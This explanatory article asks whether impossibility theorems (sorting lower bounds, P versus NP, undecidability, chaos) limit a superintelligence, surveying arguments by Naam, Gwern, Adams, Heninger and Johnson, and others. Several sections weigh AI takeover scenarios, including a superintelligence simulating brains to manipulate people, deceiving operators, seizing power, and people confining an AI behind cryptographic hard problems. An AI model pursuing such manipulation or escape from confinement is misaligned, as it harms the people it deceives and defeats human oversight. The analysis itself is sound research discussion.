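# Which tasks impossibility theorems place beyond any superintelligence

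## What an impossibility theorem rules out and what it leaves open

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no method of a stated kind can meet a stated guarantee under stated assumptions. Since the 1930s, mathematicians and computer scientists have proved many such theorems about what programs can compute, how separate machines can agree, and how much data two parties must exchange. These results come up in debates about artificial intelligence because if no algorithm can do a certain job, a more intelligent designer won't find one. People disagree about how much this matters for a superintelligence, meaning a system with far more cognitive ability than any human or human group.

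In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every body, and could therefore see the future as plainly as the past. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) starts from this picture and defines superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large computing power, memory and bandwidth, that still obeys the laws of our universe. This is about the strongest form of superintelligence that physics permits. No weaker system can do what such a system can't, so its limits apply to every AI that anyone might build.

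### The parts of a theorem

What an impossibility theorem rules out depends on its task, its guarantee, its model, and sometimes an unproved assumption. The task defines the inputs and the required outputs. The guarantee is usually strict, requiring the exact answer, with certainty, on every possible input. A guarantee for every input is called a worst-case guarantee, because the hardest input of a given size determines whether a method meets it. The model lists the operations the solver may use and how much time or other resources each one uses.

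When people quote these theorems in an argument, they tend to mention the task and leave out everything else. A typical example is "Sorting takes n log n steps." It is useful here because the theorem has a short proof and this version of it is false.

### Sorting a million numbers

MIT OpenCourseWare's recorded lecture *Counting Sort, Radix Sort, Lower Bounds for Sorting* jokingly gives the structure of the subject as "theorem, proof, counterexample". The theorem applies to the comparison model, in which items are black boxes and a program can only compare two of them to find which is smaller. A program's running time in this model is measured only by the number of comparisons it makes.

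Any sorting method that works only by comparing pairs of items can be described as a tree of yes-or-no questions. The program starts at the root, makes a comparison, and goes left or right according to the answer, repeating this until it reaches a leaf, where it outputs the sorted order. A list of n different items can arrive in n! orders (n × (n−1) × … × 1), and each order needs its own leaf, so the tree needs at least n! leaves. If the program makes at most h comparisons on any input, the tree has at most 2ʰ leaves. Therefore h must be at least log₂(n!).

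Stirling's formula, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Linear-Time Sorting* (2011) uses for this step, approximates log₂(n!) as n log₂ n − 1.443n for large n. For a million items, this gives 19.93 million minus 1.44 million, or about 18.49 million comparisons. No amount of intelligence can bring the worst case below that figure. This is a lower bound, a proof that a task needs at least a certain amount of time, memory, communication or data, and it does not depend on any conjecture.

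Suppose the items are 32-bit numbers, as they often are in real computers. Each number splits into four 8-bit chunks, each with only 256 possible values. Radix sort starts with the lowest chunk. It counts how many of the million numbers have each value in that chunk, uses running totals to work out where each group starts in the output, and copies every number to its place. It repeats this for each higher chunk, keeping numbers with equal chunks in the order the previous pass left them. After four passes the list is sorted, and the program has not compared any two numbers.

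Radix sort takes a number of steps proportional to (n + b) × d for n numbers of d digits in base b, which here is 4 × (1,000,000 + 256), or roughly four million. These steps are different operations from comparisons, so 18.5 million comparisons against 4 million steps is not a speed ratio. The number of passes also depends on the hardware. *A Study of the Fundamental Performance Characteristics of GPUs and CPUs* (2020) reports that on graphics processors, the version that starts from the highest digit needs four passes, while the version that starts from the lowest needs five because it can process only 7 bits at a time.

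The lower bound on comparison sorting doesn't apply to radix sort, because radix sort reads the digits of a number, which the comparison model forbids. The theorem still holds for that model, but as an MIT lecturer says of lower bounds, "we're never actually done, because we can always change the model."

The change makes sorting less general. Radix sort needs keys with digits, and methods that exploit more structure apply to even fewer kinds of input. In *Shared-Memory Range-Tiled CDF Sort for Small-Range Integer Keys on GPUs*, Ando, Takase and colleagues (2026) sorted integers purely by counting how often each value occurs. Their method ran up to 4.39 times as fast as the best competing method when there were few possible values. Once there were 2¹⁸ possible values (about 262,000), at least one competing method was faster at every input size they tried.

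### Five ways round

Radix sort avoids the theorem's limit by using a different model of computation from the one the theorem assumes. Other workarounds drop different parts of the theorem. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay that argues against using complexity theory to bound AI, collects several of them. The usual ones fall into five types: accepting randomness, accepting approximation, handling only typical inputs, changing the model, and changing the task.

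A randomized algorithm flips coins as it runs, so its user gives up certainty about either the answer or the running time. Often this is a small loss. If one run of a test misses an error with probability 1/4, twenty independent runs will all miss it less than once in a trillion times. As the essay points out, a cosmic ray disrupting the hardware soon becomes a more likely cause of a mistake. Randomness can also be useful until someone finds a method that doesn't need it. For decades, the only linear-time method for finding the cheapest set of links that connects a network was randomized. Aaronson (2026), in the blog post *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that three researchers posted a method without coin flips in November 2026, and that the main ideas came from an AI model.

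When an exact answer is too hard to compute, an approximate one may still be within reach. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour through a list of cities. By 2007, people had found a route for a "world tour" of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the best possible length. Closing that last fraction of a percent can take an enormous amount of computation. For some problems, even a rough approximation is as hard to find as the exact answer.

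Programmers who choose an algorithm for its performance on typical inputs give up protection against rare bad ones. Quicksort, a popular sorting method, is usually faster than merge sort, so many programs use it even though its worst-case running time on n items grows with n² instead of n log n. That choice is sensible unless an attacker can stall the program by feeding it those worst cases. A limit that hardly matters in engineering may therefore matter against an adversary.

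Changing the model of computation gives up generality, as with radix sort, and requires the new operation to be physically available. Changing the task instead leaves the original problem unsolved. For example, a warehouse owner whose robots steer worse than human workers can mark the floor with painted lines or barcodes that the robots use to keep track of their position. The robots still can't find their way around an arbitrary building. The owner has decided they don't need to, and whether that decision is right can't be settled by a theorem.

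The ways around an impossibility theorem depend on the theorem. Sorting n items by yes-or-no comparisons takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons on average, even if the algorithm flips coins or the items arrive in random order, because a binary decision tree with n! leaves can't have a lower average depth. An algorithm can avoid this limit by reading the items' digits instead of only comparing items, or by producing a list that is only roughly in order.

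### P, NP and limits that depend on a conjecture

Most arguments about AI and computational hardness rely on two classes of problem, P and NP. P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates the difference with Sudoku, where finding the solution can be painstaking but checking a completed grid takes seconds.

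In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the bigger example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A program can easily check a proposed group by looking up its 44,850 pairs. Finding such a group is hard because a network of a billion people contains more than 10²⁰⁸⁵ groups of 300, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all.

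A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast procedure that turns any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so a fast method for B yields a fast method for A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, which makes it at least as hard as all of them. Finding a group of mutual friends is NP-hard when the group's size is part of the input, as are the travelling salesman problem and deciding whether three colors suffice for a map. Tens of thousands of problems in NP reduce to one another, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none does.

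NP-hardness alone proves no lower bound. Any limit that rests on it also depends on P ≠ NP, which remained unproved in early December 2026, though Aaronson puts his confidence in it at 96%. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* explains that if P ≠ NP, not even a superintelligence can run a deterministic algorithm that solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. A particular instance may still have some regularity that a solver can exploit, or may be solvable with a heuristic, a method that usually works well but isn't guaranteed to work on every input.

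A polynomial-time algorithm can still be impractical. If the group size stays fixed at 300, trying every group takes about n³⁰⁰ steps, which is polynomial, so the problem is technically in P but no easier to solve. Computational Complexity similarly notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, and that existing solvers could work fine on the problems people care about even if P differs from NP.

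The assumption behind a conditional result can also be disproved or proved. In October 2026 OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how slow every algorithm must be on a standard logic problem. Many hardness results had assumed it, including the result that brute force is essentially optimal for finding groups of mutual friends. Those results have lost their support, though that doesn't make them false, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) lists a proof of the unique games conjecture, an assumption behind many limits on approximation, among the results OpenAI released that month. Limits that depended on the conjecture now depend only on P ≠ NP.

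### Four families of limits

The theorems cited in discussions of superintelligence mostly fall into four families. Hardness theorems bound the time or memory that a computation needs, as with sorting and, if P ≠ NP, the NP-hard problems. Undecidability is the extreme case, in which no program answers every instance correctly, however long it runs.

Consensus theorems are about separate machines that must agree on one value even though some may fail. The best known is the FLP theorem of 1985, which shows that no deterministic method is certain to reach agreement when messages can take arbitrarily long and one machine may crash.

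Communication theorems give the minimum number of bits that parties holding different data must exchange to compute a joint result. This minimum stays the same no matter how long or how cleverly each party thinks.

Results about chaos concern physical systems in which small errors grow exponentially, so forecasts are no longer useful beyond a prediction horizon. Heninger and Johnson give weather as the classic case, where simulations more than about ten days ahead do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate.

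Unlimited computing power would affect these families differently. A machine with no limit on its speed could try all 10²⁰⁸⁵ groups of friends, so NP-hardness would not stop it. But the observable universe has only around 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a real superintelligence can't search that way, and hardness can still limit it. Undecidability, the consensus and communication theorems, and the growth of errors in chaotic systems would limit even a machine with an infinitely fast processor.

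### Ceilings and the room above humans

A ceiling is the best performance that any agent, however intelligent, could reach on a task. Showing that a task has a ceiling doesn't show that humans are already close to it, but people often conflate the two claims when they argue about superintelligence.

Any algorithm that sorts a million items by comparing them needs at least 18.49 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a standard textbook algorithm, never needs more than 18.95 million. A superintelligence confined to comparisons could therefore reduce the worst-case number by at most about 2.5%.

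Perfect play is the upper limit in chess, but humans turned out to be far below it. *Complexity no Bar to AI* compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading chess program of 2016. The gap implies that Komodo would score about 0.94 points per game against him. Deciding who wins from a given Go position may be harder than any problem in NP, yet programs have surpassed the best human players.

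Heninger and Johnson describe two ways a task can leave little room to outperform humans. It may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even a superintelligence can't be very good at it. They argue that some predictions about the human brain are of the hard kind, and they grant that many other tasks leave ample room. *Complexity no Bar to AI* concludes that complexity classes show, at most, that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent. These positions are closer than they sound, because a proof that nobody is omnipotent shows that limits exist but not where they are. Locating a limit requires a numerical bound on the task people actually face, and judging the remaining room requires a measurement of how close existing methods come to that bound. The sorting example supplies both.

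## The case that these theorems limit any intelligence

Programs that sort by comparison already come within about 2.5% of the best possible worst case, so a more intelligent sorter could do almost no better. Several writers think much of what people expect from a superintelligence is similarly limited by the difficulty of the task rather than the ability of the solver. Ramez Naam argues on these grounds that AI won't rapidly improve itself. Keith Adams argues that people could use hard problems to confine an AI. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson argue that no intelligence can predict some parts of human behavior, which would make people harder to manipulate.

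### Self-improvement at a rising price

In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge suggested that an AI smarter than humans would build a still smarter one in less time, and that this would keep happening faster. Naam disputed this in two guest posts on Charlie Stross's blog. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam objected that "most real-world problems don't scale linearly", so doubling the effort usually brings less than double the result. Hertling (2014) recommended both posts but argued against them in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*.

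His main example is computational chemistry, which began in the 1950s. A dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power than it did then, but nobody solves the Schrödinger equation exactly for systems with more than a few electrons, because the computation required grows too quickly with system size. Chemists use approximations instead. The fastest and least accurate of these take time proportional to N² for a system of size N, so a computer twice as fast can handle a system only √2 (about 1.41) times as large in the same time.

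Naam then supposes, by analogy, that designing an intelligence is also an N² problem. In his original wording, which *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor "only 70% as intelligent as itself". He got 70% by dividing by √2 (1/√2 is about 0.707) when he should have multiplied. An AI with twice the team's ability does twice the work in the same time, which is enough to solve an N² problem √2 times as large. The successor is therefore about 41% more intelligent than the AI that designed it. Naam's updated post gives the corrected figure, rounded to 40%.

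His conclusion survives the correction. In the follow-up post, "Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye", the team has an intelligence of 1 and can build an AI with an intelligence of 2. If difficulty grows with the square, that job takes 2² = 4 units of work. The new AI works twice as fast, so it does 8 units in the same time, enough to build an intelligence of √8 = 2.83. The next versions reach 3.36 and 3.67. The gains shrink from 41% to 19% to 9%, and all the later gains together multiply the first AI's intelligence by

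2^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2.

The sequence therefore approaches 4, which is twice the first AI and four times the team, and never passes it.

Paul Baumbart, a reader of Naam's blog, graphed the same process with difficulty growing at other rates, and intelligence leveled off in nearly every case where difficulty grew faster than linearly. If difficulty grows as intelligence to the power p, the limit is 2^(p/(p−1)) times the team's intelligence, which is 2.83 times for p = 3, 8 times for p = 1.5 and 2,048 times for p = 1.1. There is no limit for p = 1, and difficulty that grows only slightly faster than linearly would still allow a large gain in intelligence. Naam thinks difficulty could easily grow steeply, since finding exact travelling salesman tours and modeling quantum systems both get exponentially harder with size. His model counts any hardware the AI designs for itself but leaves out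 faster chips that would have arrived anyway.

Nobody has measured p for designing intelligence, so this is a model and not a theorem. Naam's real-world evidence is Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people, and probably millions of processor cores, to design better processors that then run the software for designing the next ones. Despite this feedback, the time chips take to double in performance has stayed roughly constant. He also points out that the first AI smarter than a human won't be smarter than all the people who contributed to it and its hardware. He does think people can build such minds. Dettmers, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argues that progress requires steeply more resources because of the physics of hardware, where moving data takes time and energy.

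Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, drew a related lesson about jobs in Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us*. In the early 1960s NASA still employed people to do calculations by hand. Machines took over the arithmetic, yet NASA now has far more programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists than it ever had human computers. He argues that each increase in computing power brings another class of problems within reach, and people have to find efficient ways to solve them. He expects this work to continue, "at least for now", because theorists have proved that some problems will always be hard or impossible for computers. The theorems support his claim that hard problems will remain, but he relies on the history to claim that people will be needed to work on them.

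### Confining an AI with hard problems

Adams (2026), who helped start Facebook's AI research lab in 2013, objects to the way people argue about superintelligence. The essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, written for the investment firm Pebblebed, points out that no concept in mathematics or computer science corresponds to "intelligence". Nobody can prove theorems about it, calculate bounds on it or test a system for it. Abbreviations such as AGI and ASI sound more precise but have the same problem. People who use them tend to assume that a superintelligence has godlike powers of computation and then debate whether it could deceive its operators or seize the power grid.

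Hardness does have a definition, and Adams thinks its generality makes it the better starting point. Complexity theory ignores the details of the machine and classifies problems by every possible method of solving them, including methods nobody has thought of yet. If packing a bag with the most valuable items under a weight limit is hard in this sense, it is hard for any mind that runs on the kinds of computer we know how to build. Problems like this come up so often that Adams expects them to limit an AI much as they limit people.

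He also thinks people should deliberately use hard problems to obstruct AI, as cryptographers do to obstruct attackers. In RSA, a widely used encryption system, the owner of a key picks two large prime numbers and publishes their product. Multiplying the primes is quick, but anyone else who wants the private key has to recover them from the product or find some other way in. As long as no fast method exists, greater intelligence won't get an attacker past this step.

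Adams concedes that P ≠ NP is unproved, and that a fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would break all practical cryptography. He calls this possibility a pinhole. He also does not claim to have worked out how to turn cryptography into AI safety. He argues more firmly that anyone who wants governments to nationalize the AI industry or ban whole branches of research should have a theory at least as rigorous as computational complexity.

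By late 2026, AI was challenging the assumptions behind cryptography. Zhang (2026), in *What AI Cannot Solve*, cites AI-assisted attacks that Anthropic published in July on HAWK, a candidate scheme for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack broke a system in use. Zhang worries that AI may discover new algorithms, which can undermine an assumption in a way faster hardware can't. Zhang therefore asks whether cryptography could rest on problems that no algorithm can solve in general, such as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

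That idea is far from a working cipher. An undecidable problem can still have easy instances, and a cipher relies on particular instances. Its users must be able to quickly generate puzzles along with their secret answers, and those puzzles must be hard for everyone else. If the answer is a string of fixed length, an attacker can find it by trying every string, so security again depends on how long the search takes. Zhang's sample scheme hides one bit using quadratic equations whose solution the sender and receiver share. It is secure only if no fast algorithm can find a solution, which is another unproved assumption. Zhang presents the idea as a research program and says that undecidability doesn't guarantee security by itself.

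### From atoms to manipulation

The argument from chaos doesn't depend on a conjecture about algorithms. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), which Heninger and Johnson wrote as part of the same investigation as their essay on omniscience, uses pinball to illustrate a low limit on prediction. Nobody can plan a shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns. A superhuman player would have to win by reacting faster, or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board.

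Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the prediction horizon of a chaotic system as

T = (1/λ) log(δ/(Cε)),

where ε is the initial error, δ is the largest error the forecaster will accept, λ is the rate at which errors grow, and C is a constant. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same fixed amount of time. Heninger and Johnson add that some uncertainty will always remain. Instruments have finite precision, outside forces intrude, and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out perfect knowledge at the scale of atoms.

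Whether this matters for people depends on whether atomic uncertainty can grow until it changes what someone does. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) follows the question up through the scales of the body:

- **Atoms.** Thermal and quantum noise dominate. Tracking the individual motions of atoms would make it possible to violate the second law of thermodynamics, so even a superintelligence can't do it.
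- **Large molecules.** Some of them amplify quantum effects elsewhere in biology. European robins, for example, seem to sense the Earth's magnetic field through the spins of paired electrons. Heninger and Johnson know of no evidence for anything similar in the human brain.
- **Single neurons.** These can fire steadily, periodically or chaotically, including under conditions close to those in a living animal.
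- **Networks of neurons.** In one network from a guinea pig's brain, uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. In the retinas of salamanders and humans, the response to a flashing light repeats with every flash at low frequencies, then with every second flash above 9 flashes per second and every fourth above 12. Above 15 it becomes chaotic.
- **The whole brain.** During an epileptic seizure, electrical activity is clearly chaotic, and uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. For normal activity, researchers disagree about whether the recordings show chaos or noise.

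With these doubling times, better instruments would extend predictions only a little. Measuring a million times more precisely adds about 20 doubling times, which is 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for the guinea pig network and 6 to 10 seconds for a seizure.

The argument's weak point is that non-chaotic behavior also occurs at every scale. If the noise averages out at any scale, it never reaches the scales above. Engineers design computers this way, so that bits stay at 0 or 1 however their atoms move. Heninger and Johnson find no scale in the brain that is always this stable. They think noise is likely amplified through every scale in at least some important parts of the brain, some of the time.

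A superintelligence might try to manipulate someone by simulating that person's brain, testing thousands of messages on the copy and sending the one that works best. If chaos makes the copy drift from the original, the test results don't apply to the person. AI Impacts estimates that the chaotic parts of the brain can be predicted for only about a second. That is roughly the time it takes for an error in the copy to double, so a very precise copy might stay accurate somewhat longer, but not for the days or weeks that an elaborate plan would need. Steering the person by constant correction would be no easier, because the corrections would have to arrive more than once a second, some of them at microscopic points inside the brain.

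This leaves the manipulator with rules of thumb about how people tend to behave, which humans also use. Heninger and Johnson think it plausible that the ceiling on persuasion is fairly low. They suggest checking this against the most effective brainwashing humans have managed, but they had not done so. They also accept that much of human behavior is predictable, that it is hard to prove a system with many variables chaotic, and that people can sometimes control chaos or engineer it away.

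Heninger and Johnson are more cautious than some of their allies, such as Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who argued in 2022 that intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones. Barak and Edelman cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive scores than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. On this view, humans aided by narrow AI could compete successfully with a superintelligence. Heninger and Johnson agree that extra intelligence brings smaller gains in chaotic domains, but doubt that the gains fall close to zero.

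### Plans too large to search

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, combines the arguments from hardness and unpredictability. He argues against the scenario in which an AI with one fixed goal, such as making paperclips, first gathers power and removes every obstacle. To find the best plan, the AI would have to compare possible sequences of events, and there are more of these than any physical computer could handle. Even a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. The obstacles to a paperclip factory include hurricanes, termites, rust and software bugs, and a remedy for one can create another. For example, replacing wood with metal stops the termites but brings rust.

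Heuristics would shrink the search, but Heylighen argues that most of them work only for particular kinds of problem. Language models narrow the search by learning from human writing which next steps are plausible, and he thinks they pick up human values in the process. An AI that ignored everything but its goal would lose that guidance and face the whole search again.

He also expects extra reasoning to bring diminishing returns in dealing with societies, markets and people, where reliable information is scarce, and cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's prediction that AI may not greatly outperform human experts at many such tasks. Self-improvement has the same problem, because an AI that rewrites its own code still needs instruments, experiments and time to learn anything new about the outside world. The AI is limited by a shortage of data in Heylighen's argument, and by a shortage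 of design effort in Naam's.

Ganguly sketches a proof that no algorithmic agent can calculate its own prediction horizon, or how far ahead it can predict accurately, for every chaotic environment. The agent would have to verify its accuracy from every starting state over unlimited times, which he argues would require solving the halting problem. He calls such limits "structural rather than architectural", meaning that a larger or better-designed system would still have them. The result doesn't prevent an agent from estimating the horizon of one particular system, as weather forecasters do.

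### One premise, different conclusions

All these writers attribute the limit to the task or the available information, so it applies to a superintelligence as much as to a person. Gopinathan and the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, among others, reason the same way from different theorems, Gopinathan about teams of AI agents and van Rooij about the intractability of learning to behave like a human.

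One of these arguments can be wrong while another is right. If designing intelligence turns out to be easy, Naam is wrong about self-improvement, but a superintelligence still can't plan a long pinball shot. If self-improvement is slow, an AI might still find an algorithm that breaks a cipher.

They would also protect people in different ways. Slow self-improvement would give people time to respond. A barrier made of hard problems works only if somebody builds it and the AI has no way around it. Nobody has to build a low limit on prediction, but it rules out only plans that depend on precise forecasts, and an AI that needs to persuade only some fraction of a large audience can do without them. *From AGI to ASI (2026)* grants that theoretical limits bind a superintelligence but suggests that they "may be quite vacuous" in practice, since heuristics and approximations often perform very well.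 This reply is central to the opposing case.

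## The case that they seldom touch the tasks that matter

A theorem can apply to every possible intelligence and still make no difference to anything an AI would want to do. Getting from "this problem is hard" to "AI will change little" takes several more steps, which pessimists often leave unstated. The pseudonymous writer Gwern spells them out in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, starting from Naam's posts and filling in the gaps:

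1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the problems are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than the others.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent will have only small long-term effects.
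7. If each AI has small effects, all AIs together have small effects.
8. So AI as a whole will change little.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows if every step holds. But the chain needs all of them, and the essay finds fault with most.

### Where the chain breaks

Step 1 leaves out what the theorems assume. NP-hardness limits methods that must return the exact answer on every input, and few real jobs require that. Delivery companies and software engineers routinely solve useful instances of NP-hard problems. Myhrvold, who expected hard problems to keep people in work, named chess and Go as games machines already play at superhuman levels. As Gwern points out, these games are computationally hard too, so hardness alone doesn't stop machines from outperforming people. AI can also take on jobs that people wouldn't attempt. For example, the neural network PlaNet estimates where in the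 world someone took a photograph.

Step 3 ignores speed. Complexity classes describe how running time grows with the size of a problem and, by design, leave out how fast the machine is. Gwern argues that careful programming and specialized chips can make a program run orders of magnitude faster, and so handle much larger problems. The gain depends on the growth rate. With a thousandfold speedup, an agent can solve problems about 32 times as large if the time grows with N², where N is the problem's size, and 10 times as large if it grows with N³. But if each added item doubles the time, the same speedup allows only about ten more items. To go much further on those problems, an AI needs a better method or an easier version of the task.

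It can also use more resources. Naam calculated that an AI would never exceed four times the intelligence of the team that built the first one, but he assumed that every generation had the same hardware and the same amount of time. Under his own square law, building an intelligence of 8 takes 64 units of work. An AI with an intelligence of 2 does 8 units per period, so it could build one in a single period with eight times the hardware, or in eight periods with the same hardware. If each generation instead works until it can double its intelligence, the first four doublings take 1, 2, 4 and 8 periods. This removes the ceiling, but progress is still much too slow for the sudden takeoff Naam was arguing against. Gwern adds that an intelligence explosion only has to end above the human level to matter.

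Steps 4 and 5 assume that a small advantage earns a small reward, but the reward can be large when there are rivals. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and a shipping company with a profit margin of a few percent gains a lot by planning its routes 1% better. Small advantages can also accumulate. The assumption can still hold where there are no rivals, as when a city plans its bus routes 1% better and saves roughly 1% of the fuel.

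Gwern also compares animals by neuron count. A mouse has 71 million neurons, 284 times as many as a fly, but it's hard to argue that it's 284 times smarter. Humans have 86 billion, about 113 times as many as a cat. Those extra neurons may have brought diminishing returns, but humans still went to the moon and drove countless species to extinction. So added brainpower can have enormous consequences even with diminishing returns. The comparison is weaker evidence about minds above ours, because it stops at humans. Neuron counts are also a rough guide to intelligence, since elephants have three times as many as we do, which Gwern attributes partly to their huge bodies.

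Step 7 fails if AIs are easy to copy. Finding and training a human Go champion takes millions of children to choose from and at least 15 years, while anyone with a champion program can copy it to another computer. Billions of AIs could transform society even if none of them outperformed a person at any task. On exponentially hard problems, a million copies can handle only about 20 more items than one, but the objection to step 7 doesn't depend on solving larger problems.

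Gwern concludes that complexity shows at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent. To establish a meaningful limit on AI, someone would have to show how the performance of algorithms affects an agent's ability on many tasks, and how that ability affects economic, military or social outcomes. The essay doesn't do that analysis either. It shows that the pessimist's conclusion lacks support, but not that AI will far surpass people. It also doesn't rule out narrower arguments. Adams, for example, can reject the eight-step chain and still expect a cipher to stop an AI.

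### Heuristics and single instances

In the introduction to *P ?= NP*, a survey of the P versus NP problem, Aaronson (2017) makes a point that Gwern's essay quotes. If P ≠ NP, the limit plausibly applies to human brains as well as computers, so it is not a difference between them. Robots could defeat humanity without fast solutions to every NP problem. They would only need to outthink us, using rules of thumb less flawed than the ones evolution gave us.

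Aaronson is right about what P ≠ NP leaves open, but that doesn't show that much better heuristics exist or that an AI would find them. There are signs of room for improvement in mathematics, at least. In *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson calls mathematics as humans practice it "an extremely hit-or-miss business", in which people rely on heuristics and normally don't care about arbitrary questions.

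*10 quick takes about AGI* argues that a theorem about all instances implies little about any one of them. This is strictly correct, because for any single instance there is a fast program that just prints the answer. The difficulty is in finding that answer. A one-line program could also print an encryption key, but an attacker who has to guess a 256-bit key still faces 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. So a single instance can be hopeless in practice even though no worst-case theorem covers it.

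In the comments on that post, one participant concedes that some ciphers will probably hold even against a superintelligence, but asks why this would matter if the AI could take you and your computer apart atom by atom. The participant doubts that developing such a technology would require solving an intractable problem, because people have designed engines and computer processors, a task that would also be intractable if engineers had to try designs at random. Someone who had never seen a processor might well guess that nobody could design one.

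The participant calls this weak evidence, and one weakness is that it counts only successes. Processors exist because people found a way to design them, and the designs that people abandoned as hopeless aren't counted. Aaronson sees the same bias in the claim that heuristics are almost always good enough, since people don't try the searches they "know" are hopeless. One of his examples is a search for a 10-megabyte program that reproduces most of Wikipedia in a reasonable time.

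Human success at a task also doesn't show how much better a superintelligence could do. People have good methods for sorting by comparison as well as for designing processors, and the sorting methods can hardly be improved. To find out whether processor design has more room for improvement, someone would have to compare existing processors with the best that physics allows, or build an AI that designs better ones.

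### Planning around chaos

The broad argument from chaos is that a superintelligence couldn't plan well enough to take over, because plans depend on predictions, and chaotic systems are common and can't be predicted for long. Critics reply that the same reasoning would show that humans can't plan well enough to build cities or reach the moon. To explain why chaos would stop a superintelligence when it hasn't stopped us, the argument's defenders must also claim that humans have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world. That claim is hard to defend if you expect science and engineering to keep advancing.

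The reply works against people who infer limits on intelligence in general directly from limits on prediction. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* attributes this view to Lawrence, who wrote in 2016 that beyond some point in the future "things become too misty to compute". The reply is weaker against Heninger and Johnson, who argue for low ceilings on particular predictions but accept that other tasks leave ample room. Human success at those other tasks doesn't raise the ceiling on forecasting an individual brain.

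A good planner can also choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows roughly fivefold each time the ball hits a disk, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disk after 12 bounces. Professional players avoid this problem by catching the ball with a flipper and repeatedly sending it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers.

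In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a critic objects that the 12-bounce figure does not limit a player's score. The conclusion about skill would be the same if the figure were 13 or 1,200. As a counterexample to any general link between chaos and ability, the critic describes an agent with two possible actions. One leads into a completely unpredictable environment, and the other always gives the maximum reward. The agent will learn to take the second every time without needing to understand the first. Someone who only wanted a high score could also bypass the game, for example by moving the ball with magnets or opening the back of the machine. In other cases, an agent might steer a chaotic system instead of avoiding it.

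The two-action example assumes that a safe, rewarding option exists. Pinball has one because its designers built the ramp. A couple who must know whether it will rain on their wedding day two months from now can't find out, whatever they do. But they can book a hall so that rain doesn't matter. Chaos limits their ability to predict the weather much more than their ability to have a good wedding.

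### Hard for everyone

Some complexity theorists think hardness is a real obstacle to some tasks but doesn't necessarily protect people from AI. Aaronson's survey supports both points. He agrees that heuristics often work, but says "the entire field of cryptography is about making the assumption false". Results that grew out of the PCP theorem also show that, unless P = NP, many NP problems have no fast algorithm for even a reasonably good approximation. Aaronson adds in his answers to the poll that a request for the best possible solution "often has a way of finding the hard instances for us".

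The standard an agent has to meet therefore matters a lot. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* gives the example of scheduling a meeting for a dozen people. An agent can often find a decent solution quickly, but the work can grow exponentially as the standard rises. The post's author mostly agrees with Gwern and regards complexity as a soft limit that applies in some circumstances. In a LessWrong comment on *Complexity no Bar to AI*, another reader calls complexity a decent guide to difficulty, especially when it measures the average case for an approximate answer.

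Theory can sometimes identify the hard instances in advance. *When Are Results from Computational Complexity Not Too Coarse?* (Dalcy, 2024) gives the example of exact inference in a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how uncertain quantities depend on one another. The general problem is NP-hard, but the difficulty depends on the network's treewidth, a number that is small when the diagram is close to a branching tree. For 1,000 yes-or-no quantities, a standard method needs tables with at most about 64,000 entries in total if the treewidth is 5. If the treewidth is 50, the tables could need about two billion billion entries. A superintelligence using that method would find the first network easy and the second extremely hard, just as we do.

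Such limits often fail to protect people because people face the same difficulty. Go programs, for example, can beat people without playing perfectly. A hard problem gives people an advantage only if the AI has to solve it, an approximate solution is useless, and there is no other way to get the same result.

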